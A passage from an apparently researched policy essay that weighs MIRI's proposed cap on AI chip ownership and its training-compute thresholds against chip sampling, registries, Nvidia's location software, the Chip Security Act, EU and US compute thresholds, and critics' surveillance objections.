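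Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s, and inspectors want to enforce MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Shavit assumes that chips run at full speed, about 10^15 FLOP/s, which makes detection harder because the cheater needs fewer chips. Doing 10^24 FLOP in 30 days would take 386 chips, or 0.39% of the total. If each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 30 days. One randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.37% chance of revealing the run. To have a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors would need to examine 627 chips a month, or about 7,600 a year.

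A slower run would use fewer chips at a time but go through more rounds of inspection, so the owner would gain very little. More importantly, weights saved before a run crosses the threshold don't prove a violation, so the calculation applies to a run that continues to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Catching one that stops at 10^24 would take about twice as many inspections.

Several owners could also split a training run between them, so inspectors might have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. With 30 million H100-equivalents, they would need to examine about 2.3 million chips a year. Shavit expects an inspector to check at least 1,000 a year, so about 2,300 inspectors would be needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, 23 inspectors would be enough.

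Sampling therefore works much better for enforcing rules on the largest training runs than for enforcing limits as low as MIRI's. But 2,300 inspectors may be no more than MIRI's plan would need, since at ten resident inspectors per site they would cover only 230 sites.

Shavit's scheme also has technical gaps. The firmware must be able to locate the weights in memory, and it can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Until somebody solves that problem, some chips would need exemptions, and inspectors could vouch only for the chips that owners had agreed to have monitored. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them.

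### What a chip registry would record

Inspectors can't draw a fair sample without a complete list of chips. Shavit proposes tracking each chip from the factory and recording who owns it. Inspections would also check the list, because an owner who had secretly resold a chip couldn't produce it when inspectors asked. MIRI's register covers only clusters above its cap, but sampling would require a register that also includes individual chips in smaller holdings.

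Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry to which chipmakers and sellers would report transfers. A national agency could more easily keep a registry of its own. In a 2023 CNAS paper on smuggling, Fist and Grunewald recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security register exported AI chips and inspect some of them at random. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before the United States Congress, adopted part of this proposal. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

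An American registry would be simpler to set up, but the US government would learn where foreign companies keep their hardware. The Chinese government would probably want an international body to hold the records, or at least equal access to them.

Resale would be the hardest event to record if only the seller had to report it. A safer rule would hold the seller responsible until the buyer confirmed the chip had arrived. Licenses that expire would make the registry more accurate, because an unregistered buyer couldn't renew one.

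Scrapped chips would need the same oversight as under MIRI's plan, so small owners might have to send broken ones to a collection point where inspectors could check the serial numbers and watch the chips being destroyed. That would be less disruptive than moving working servers, but the registry would still create regular work for laboratories and small companies that MIRI's 16-chip cap would mostly leave alone.

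### Nvidia's location software and its case against a kill switch

Nvidia has already built one of these mechanisms. In December 2025, it was privately demonstrating software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. It made the product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026.

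TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers. The program reads measurements from the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It works with Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and correctly configured.

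The software was optional at first. In November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips (Bloomberg, relayed by Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, shortly after Jensen Huang returned as chief executive, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at all "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI computing, outside the United States. The neoclouds would use it to show the Bureau of Industry and Security where their chips are.

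Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it hasn't announced penalties for companies that refuse. The software covered more than 100,000 chips by the time of the announcement. Even if all were B200s, that would be about 230,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the world's stock.

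Fleet Intelligence can't switch a chip off. Wccftech reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025) that Nvidia, when it announced the software, stressed that it contained no "kill switch". If an owner removed the program, the reports would stop, which might prompt a visit, but the chips would keep working.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's objections in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hidden way to control or disable a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. His main example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages and turned out to have serious security flaws. He distinguished hidden controls from optional software for finding a lost phone,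 because the phone's owner controls that software.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to take this position, because foreign customers might reasonably prefer a slower chip to one that Washington could turn off. China's internet regulator has questioned the company about possible back doors, which Nvidia denies having.

Reber's argument is strongest against a single master key that could disable millions of chips at once, and weaker against expiring licenses. A thief who stole the regulator's key could keep unauthorized chips running, but couldn't shut down other people's chips without also blocking their renewals. A long failure at the regulator could still interrupt services at hospitals or banks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions that hardware could require authorization from several parties. That would make a stolen key less useful, but if every party had to agree, any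 one of them could stop the chips by withholding approval.

### The Chip Security Act and related bills

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government about suspected diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

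The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that month that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The release of Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable and weakens the association's objection, at least where customers are honest.

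Infobae reports that the bill would let companies comply through site inspections or sworn statements instead of signals from the chip. Signals are the hardest of the three to evade, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that they would also be the cheapest.

In early December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the defense legislation that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. If Congress passed the bill that month and kept the original deadline, the requirement would start around the middle of 2027.

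Two other bills in the package are more conventional export controls. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would be much closer to the researchers' designs. It would require operators of advanced chips to have licenses and each chip to verify its license before connecting.

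The Chip Security Act would give MIRI's inspectors only part of what they need. It applies only to exports, while most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. A chip's location also doesn't reveal what it is computing or who is using it over the internet. If officials found a chip in the wrong country, the act would give them no way to disable it.

### How far MIRI disagrees

Scher and colleagues accept that good enough built-in controls could make gathering the chips unnecessary, and Article VII already allows inspectors to use features on the chips, including ones that engineers add later. MIRI disagrees with supporters of built-in controls mainly over how long governments would have to wait for the controls and what to do about chips already in use.

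Scher and colleagues take their development times from a CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, which gives separate estimates for different kinds of attacker. The attacker relevant to MIRI is a capable government that might cheat in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. The report estimates that ideal protection against such a government would take two to five years to develop, though less secure and possibly workable options could be ready within months. In November 2025, almost two years after the report, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they counted the two to five years from then.

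Governments would then have to deploy the protection. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that this might take four years if it required new chips. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking them. By these estimates, retrofitted chips would be ready between late 2028 and late 2032, and new ones would be widespread between late 2031 and late 2034. The faster route would require governments to find the existing chips, which is also the first step in MIRI's plan.

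Owners of existing chips can decline a firmware update. Shavit suggests that chips could prove well before an inspection that they were running the required firmware, and could block a return to older versions. These measures would reveal that an owner had refused the update but would not prevent the refusal.

Governments and chipmakers can also reward cooperation. A second CNAS report (December 2024) proposed exempting exported hardware from new restrictions if it had approved security features. Nvidia is already using access to its chips to persuade cloud companies to install its software. Such incentives should work on companies that want to buy more chips, but they would do little to sway a government with a secret cluster, the case that worries MIRI most.

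The number of chips without strong controls would keep rising until secure chips were ready, although supporters could reply that old chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. If the stock kept growing as fast as it did in the year to mid-2026, it would exceed 100 million H100-equivalents by late 2027, the earliest date in MIRI's estimate. Waiting for better hardware would therefore leave governments with many more chips to find, retrofit or replace.

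Progress in 2026 supports the estimate that simpler mechanisms would take months. Nvidia widely released its location software, Fleet Intelligence, about five months after demonstrating it. But this progress doesn't justify shortening the two-to-five-year estimate by much, because Fleet Intelligence runs on the owner's servers and isn't meant to withstand a hostile government. Flexible guarantees and embedded license checks still appear to be at the design stage or in early development.

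An earlier Nvidia control also gives reason for caution. In 2021, the company used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards. Shavit cites this as a precedent for his scheme, but by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had released software that removed the limit. A government trying to defeat treaty controls would have far more money and expertise than NiceHash, although the controls' designers would presumably also put much more effort into security.

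Rival governments would need to trust the hardware as well. China would want evidence that American chips contained only the agreed controls, and the United States would want the same for Huawei's. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to confirm that a factory made a chip as designed. It recommends combining several techniques because no single one gives enough protection. Inspectors can avoid much of this problem by using their own instruments to measure power or network traffic from outside the chip, which is a strong reason to keep inspectors on site until the combined techniques have been proven.

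Governments could also use the two approaches in turn, gathering the chips now, retrofitting them in the declared facilities, and returning them to their owners once the controls had withstood serious attacks. The university lab might get its servers back in late 2028 at the earliest, when its H100s would probably be near the end of their useful life.

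## The view that law should set thresholds for training runs

The main laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States regulate the companies that train the largest models, which they identify mainly by the number of FLOP used in training. These laws don't limit how many chips people can own. Governments have so far mostly adopted neither MIRI's approach nor built-in controls.

This approach affects far fewer people. Under MIRI's assumptions about speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the line in California's law, would take one H100 about 28 million hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $56 million. A run at MIRI's Strict Threshold would cost about $560,000, which some university departments could afford. Under the present laws, the university lab with 24 H100s would keep its servers, and nobody would have to locate or inspect them. The lab would need about 13 years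 of continuous work to reach even the European Union's line of 10^25 FLOP.

Sastry and colleagues recommended guardrails that fit this approach well. They would use controls on computing power only against risks that justify acting before any harm occurs, and would periodically review which technologies to control. Legislators who set a threshold too low can easily raise it, at least in principle, whereas a government that has moved thousands of clusters would struggle to return them.

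### What each threshold triggers

| Law or proposal | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, guidance on general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
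| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | A public report on each new model and reports of critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| MIRI's Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Approval before the run and monitoring during it | Proposal |
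| MIRI's Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | Proposal |

Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same family of state measures.

A developer that crosses one of the legal thresholds has to report the run, test the model or publish its precautions, but it needs no permission to train. MIRI's proposal would ban runs above its Strict Threshold, which is a hundredth of California's figure. The Coalition Technical Body could authorize larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, but the United States or China could veto them.

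The European Union's powers come closest to those MIRI proposes. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3% is €1.5 billion. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is negligible for a company of that size.

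MIRI doubts that duties like these would be enough. Scher and colleagues reject strict regulation and licensing as an alternative to their plan because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A duty to evaluate a model helps only if someone can recognize a dangerous result and knows what to do about it. Incident reports are useful if early failures are small enough to learn from. Supporters of the present laws generally expect such warnings, while MIRI fears that humanity might not survive a superintelligence's first failure.

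The laws also leave out the developers that matter most to an international agreement. The EU's act doesn't apply to AI built exclusively for military or national-security purposes, and the California and New York laws are aimed at companies. A government could therefore train a model in secret for its own use without breaking any of them.

### How the European lines work

The lower European threshold is meant to identify general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's guidance, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* compares this amount of compute to that used to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset. The threshold is only indicative, because a model above it may be too specialized to count and one below it may be general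 enough. The guidance isn't legally binding.

The 10^25 threshold has more legal force because it is in the act itself. The act presumes that any general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Commission takes to mean capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, the developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

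The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Training compute therefore determines only which models officials look at by default.

Developers could try to stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs, or by compressing a finished model so that its weights are stored in fewer bits. In both cases, the European Commission's guidelines require developers to count the FLOP used for the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Without this rule, a company could use 10^26 FLOP to train one model and sell a nearly equivalent version with only a small amount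 of training on record.

The guidance is much more lenient towards customers who adapt somebody else's model. They take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third as much computing as went into the original. Austria's regulator estimates that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming its provider, which is 120 times as much as MIRI would allow. The Commission wants to spare the many firms that make small adjustments. MIRI set its post-training limit with models like Llama in mind, because their weights are already public and nobody can recall them.

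### How easily governments can revise the lines

Guidance of this kind is easy to rewrite, and the Commission changed its lower threshold before adopting it. A working paper in early 2025 suggested 10^22 FLOP, the same as MIRI's Monitored Threshold, but the final guidance that July raised the threshold to 10^23, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows.

Changing the upper line takes longer. Under the act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a "delegated act", a form of secondary law that doesn't reopen the whole statute. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not further work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, experts and several European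 governments had called for an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold is still 10^25 in the text in force after the amendments of July 27, which is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Those amendments postponed other parts of the act but left the duties on general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

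California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The legislature would have to pass any update.

Under MIRI's agreement, the head of the Technical Body could change the training thresholds or the 16-chip cap immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This is probably faster than any legislature could act, but it would also let one official outlaw a company's training run overnight.

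The EU's threshold would probably rise over time, while MIRI's would fall. The EU wants to single out the most advanced models, so it has reason to raise its threshold as ordinary models grow. MIRI wants to keep models below a fixed level of capability, so it would have to lower its threshold whenever better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power.

### American rules aimed at hardware

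Rules on owning chips are rarer than rules on training. The best-known American example was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which was in force until January 2025 and covered large computing clusters as well as training runs. Any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, according to the text on GovInfo.

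To meet the definition, a cluster had to have all its machines in a single data center, connect them with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. MIRI's definition is much broader, because chips count together if they meet any one of its tests, such as being in the same place.

At the H100's 16-bit speed, 10^20 operations per second is about 101,000 H100-equivalents, or about 6,300 times MIRI's cap. The chips alone would cost around $3 billion. But the order didn't specify a number format, and H100s work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Counting 8-bit operations would have lowered the reporting threshold to about 50,500 H100s, still more than 3,000 times MIRI's cap. Few clusters, if any, were that large when Biden signed the order.

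The Biden administration tried to control how many chips went to each country with its AI diffusion rule of January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration proposed to restrict exports to more than 100 countries. About 18 close allies could buy freely. Most other countries were in a middle group that could each import up to 790 million units of Total Processing Performance between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's limit. Companies that met certain security requirements could apply for a separate, larger allowance. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

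| Rule | Limit as written | H100-equivalents | Compared with MIRI's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster that its owner had to report | 10^20 operations per second | About 101,000 | 6,300 times |
| Diffusion rule, approved company over two years | About 320,000 advanced chips | About 320,000 | 20,000 times |
| Diffusion rule, country with a security agreement | 1.58 billion units | About 100,000 | 6,200 times |
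| Diffusion rule, other countries in the middle group | 790 million units | About 50,000 | 3,100 times |
| Diffusion rule, yearly purchases by one buyer without a license | 26.9 million units | About 1,700 | 106 times |
| November 2026 export rule, data-center capacity for companies based in China and certain other countries | 12 million units | About 760 | 47 times |
| MIRI's cap on an unmonitored cluster | 253,440 units | 16 | 1 |

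The diffusion rule's country limits applied to all of a country's ordinary buyers together, while MIRI's cap applies to each cluster. Under MIRI's agreement, a member country in the middle group might be able to hold far more than 50,000 H100-equivalents, provided that inspectors monitored them. The diffusion rule would have limited the country's imports, but no international inspectors would have monitored how the chips were used.

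The row on unlicensed purchases is the most informative comparison with MIRI's cap, because it shows what American officials considered too small to require a license. A foreign buyer could have acquired about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without one. MIRI would require the owner of even a hundredth of that number to put the chips under monitoring. Its cap is far stricter than anything the United States has attempted, though that doesn't prove the number is wrong, since the officials were trying to keep a technological lead, not to stop AI development.

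### Why MIRI needs both a cap and a threshold

A training threshold is hard to enforce on its own, because finished calculations leave no physical trace and an inspector can't tell from a model's weights how many operations produced them. Two models of the same size can look much alike even if one was trained on ten times as much data. An inspector who arrives after the run therefore depends on the developer's records. Chips can be counted before the run begins, which is why MIRI adds a limit on unmonitored hardware.

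The cap couldn't replace the threshold, either, because most of the world's chips would be in declared facilities far larger than 16 H100-equivalents, where inspectors would need to know which jobs to stop. Scher and colleagues prefer a numerical threshold because it avoids disputes about wording. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

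The threshold also defines the offense. Under MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, governments would assume that any unauthorized AI development above the training limits was an attempt to create superintelligence. They wouldn't have to prove the developer's intent, which could be almost impossible if the project were secret. The EU also bases a presumption on training compute, but a developer there can rebut it. Under MIRI's draft, a developer with a good reason for a large run would need an exception beforehand.

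The chip cap determines how long an unmonitored owner would need to reach a training threshold. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach MIRI's Strict Threshold, 20 years to reach the EU's line of 10^25 and 200 years to reach California's 10^26, but only 73 days to reach MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23. The cap therefore gives strong protection against the secret training of a large new model, but much less against the secret modification of an existing one.

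Much of the burden of MIRI's hardware rules comes from its low training threshold. To ban only runs above 10^26 FLOP, governments could impose the same two-year delay with a cap of about 1,600 H100-equivalents. For 10^25, the cap would be about 160. With either cap, inspectors would have far fewer sites to find, and the university lab could keep its servers. Someone who accepts MIRI's method but thinks its threshold is too strict could reasonably propose such a cap. MIRI would object that this would let developers train much more capable models.

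Executive Order 14110 also paired a hardware threshold with a training threshold, but the two didn't work together this way. A cluster exactly at the hardware threshold, running at full speed, would have reached the training threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. An owner with half as many chips would have needed 23 days and wouldn't have had to report the cluster. The owner would still have had to report the training run, but if the owner failed to, the government couldn't have relied on cluster reports to reveal it.

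### Whether training compute measures danger

These thresholds all use computing as a stand-in for what a model can do. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between the two is too uncertain and changes too quickly for this. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that much smaller models outperformed within a year. One of these, Llama 3 8B, took about a fifth as much computing to train. Digital Magazin similarly calls it a structural weakness of the European threshold that an efficient model below it could be more dangerous than a wasteful one just above it.

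The compute used to train models close to the frontier in 2025 supports the critics. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both would exceed MIRI's Strict Threshold, but they are at most about half the EU's threshold and far below California's. The laws apply to few firms partly because their thresholds are high enough to exclude models like these. The Commission could still designate such a model, but California's law gives no similar power.

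Sastry and colleagues warn that thresholds could also miss specialized models, some of which could be dangerous despite needing little computing power. Executive Order 14110 addressed one such case by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This approach is sensible, but it works only for dangers that officials have anticipated.

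Thresholds also don't count the extra computation that reasoning models use after training, and as algorithms improve, a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year.

Defenders mostly concede that training compute is a rough measure. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommended using it as a first filter to identify models for closer examination, and argued against using it alone to decide which precautions a developer must take. Training compute is easy to calculate and, unlike a model's abilities, can be estimated before training begins. Among models built at about the same time, those with more training are usually more capable. Hooker's comparison between a 2023 model and a 2024 one is a good argument for updating a threshold, but it is weaker evidence of how well a threshold works in a given year.

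This defense is more persuasive for the present laws than for MIRI's prohibition. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the EU's threshold has to write a notice and perhaps run some tests, whereas MIRI's proposal would prohibit such a model unless the Technical Body granted an exception. Failing to restrict a dangerous model is also worse under MIRI's assumptions, since the model might kill everyone. Scher and colleagues therefore set the threshold below the level at which they expect danger and add restrictions on research. They acknowledge that choosing thresholds involves many other considerations, which they do not discuss in full.

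The number of models above each threshold is growing quickly. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. At about the same time, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross that threshold within months. Fewer models are above 10^26, and they are harder to count because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute, but Grok 4 is well above that level.

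In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. A law written for a handful of exceptional models would then cover a large part of the industry. Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that stays at one-tenth of the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, which a regulator could examine more easily.

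A moving threshold would suit a law meant to monitor the leading developers, but it would be useless for MIRI's purpose. Each record-breaking run would raise the threshold for everyone else, and older models would no longer be covered even if they were just as dangerous as before.

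## What reviewers and other critics say about limiting chip ownership

Current laws let people own as many AI chips as they can afford. Yudkowsky and Soares would set a limit of eight, and several reviewers of their book objected. The reviewers gave the limit only a sentence or two, alongside the proposals to outlaw AI research and bomb rogue data centers. Transformer's *Book Review* called the policies draconian, and Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), used the same word for the chip monitoring. Neil Chilson, in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), described the book's measures as "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". According to Reason, Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and used to be chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission.

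### Would the limit affect gaming computers?

When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of "nine GPUs that powerful in your garage", Yudkowsky and Soares mean data-center chips such as the H100. Many people know GPUs only as gaming cards, so they could easily conclude by mistake that the two want to ban gaming computers.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card from 2025, peaks at about 420 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 0.42 of an H100. Someone could own up to 18 of them under the book's limit and up to 37 under the cap of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's drafts. At full power, 37 of these cards draw about 21 kilowatts, as much as a dozen ordinary American wall sockets can supply. Laptops and phones are much slower than the RTX 5090.

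MIRI's usual reply, that few people could afford so much hardware, is less convincing for gaming cards than for H100s. Exceeding the cap takes 38 RTX 5090s, which cost $76,000 at the list price of $2,000 each. That is about a seventh of the $500,000 that MIRI gives as the price of 16 H100s. Because the drafts' cap is based on speed and not memory, a former cryptocurrency miner might own a covered cluster without having bought a data-center chip.

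Gamers have more reason to worry about later versions of the cap. If the cap fell to a third each year, to match the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, it would be 5.3 H100-equivalents after one year, 1.8 after two, and less than a single RTX 5090 after about three years and four months. If a research ban slowed progress until the computation needed for a given AI capability halved every five years, the cap would take 26 years to fall that far. The promise that gamers have nothing to fear therefore depends on how well governments can suppress research. A treaty could reassure them by setting a minimum for the cap, but MIRI would probably hesitate to guarantee that any amount of hardware will stay safe.

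The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, makes a different mistake when it reports that Yudkowsky wants large GPU clusters closed. He demanded that in a 2023 Time article, but both 2025 drafts would let most large data centers stay open and keep running existing models.

### Private computing and surveillance

Chilson objects to much more than the eight-chip limit. He argues that a complete ban on research into a general-purpose technology, enforced by militarized international bodies, would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. AI already brings significant benefits to health and productivity, and he thinks talk of certain extinction makes people more willing to let governments and established companies control it. He also says the book rests on thought experiments and extrapolation. A libertarian would find that objection nearly decisive, believing that people should be free to own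 and use computers unless the government can show that they are endangering others.

In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that something would be lost and say the proposal brings them no joy. A broadly libertarian MIRI employee argues in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, that governments already police the world to stop people from building nuclear weapons and may soon have to police laboratories that could engineer biological ones. The employee doesn't want a global surveillance state and thinks governments could track chips while leaving almost everyone's privacy intact.

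The comparison with weapons convinces only people who already think advanced AI is comparably dangerous, and Chilson doesn't. He argues that language models predict text but don't pursue goals, and that the parts of an AI agent that plan and act are conventional software that engineers understand. This argument is weak because developers now use reinforcement learning to train the models themselves to complete long tasks. But his worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on that argument, and MIRI's point about privacy leaves the worry unaddressed.

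*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a critique of a different set of proposals for controlling AI, gives MIRI some support on surveillance. Its main complaint is that restricting software and publications would require governments to surveil engineers and researchers, but it accepts that restrictions on hardware are by far the most feasible without seriously overriding constitutional and individual rights. It adds that a measure such as total FLOP can apply equally to every company, while a licensing agency might favor large, established ones.

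The distinction between monitoring chips and restricting research helps the case for the chip cap but weakens the case for MIRI's plan as a whole. To monitor chips, governments mainly need sales records and access to certain buildings. To stop people from finding better training methods, they would have to know what researchers were writing and testing, possibly on ordinary computers. MIRI can't easily drop the research ban to satisfy civil libertarians, because without it the cap would have to keep falling as training methods improved.

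### Scott Alexander's defense of chip regulation

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the surveillance charge at length in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He was defending Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027. Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the pace of AI development, letting capabilities rise gradually instead of halting them.

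Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centers would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centers that train AI would publish basic facts about their work, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, either country could halt the chips remotely.

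Alexander compares chip regulation to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and keep their stock secure, and pharmacies enter each sale into a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He admits that the rules cause a lot of paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but he doesn't think they have turned the country into a police state. He expects chip regulation to be easier to enforce because there are fewer chip factories and larger companies own them. By his rough estimate, the AI chip industry's regulations would go from about as annoying as the average American industry's to more annoying than those of about 95% of industries. Chip prices might rise by a few percent, while the price of a given computing speed falls by 30% a year.

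Alexander also points out that the Trump administration's January 2026 conditions for selling H200s to China require chipmakers to check their customers, and their customers' customers, and to have an outside laboratory test the chips. As far as he knows, none of the people who call Plan A dystopian objected to these requirements.

Alexander thinks ordinary computers are safe from Plan A for now. According to Plan A, training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, more than even a government could gather secretly. But if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A might limit it through tradable permits or require new designs that can't train AI. At present growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

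Some readers found this more alarming than reassuring. One objection was that graphics and AI both rely on multiplying large grids of numbers, so a chip designed to block one but not the other would have to inspect its owner's work. Nvidia's failed attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards suggests that such restrictions are also hard to maintain. Others predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any legal threshold and that regulators would respond by moving it. This fear is reasonable, since MIRI's drafts already leave it unclear whether some borderline chips count as AI chips.

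One reader, who runs old server hardware at home, would accept regulation only if it never applied to a machine that an ordinary American wall socket could power. MIRI's cap of 16 H100-equivalents meets this condition today. Such a socket supplies about 1,800 watts, so a machine running on it could exceed the cap only if its chips were roughly six times as efficient as an H100. The B200 is about 1.6 times as efficient. The reader could also own six second-hand servers with eight A100s each, which total about 15 H100-equivalents. However, a single second-hand server with eight B200s would exceed the cap, so the cap will affect people who buy cheap old hardware once today's data centers begin to sell their servers.

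Alexander's argument that people already live under surveillance is less persuasive. He says that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada. This shows that AI companies already monitor their customers, but someone who dislikes this monitoring can consistently oppose more of it.

The comparison with medicines also fits Plan A better than it fits MIRI's cap. Plan A mostly targets training on the scale of the largest companies, so it would presumably matter little if its inspectors missed a few servers. MIRI wants to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, including hidden ones. Alexander contrasts the rules on medicines with the ban on cocaine, which led to unannounced police raids and street searches. For companies that register their chips, MIRI's cap would resemble the rules on medicines, but for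 small, hidden clusters it might come closer to the cocaine ban, depending on how hard governments looked for them.

### The cost to the economy

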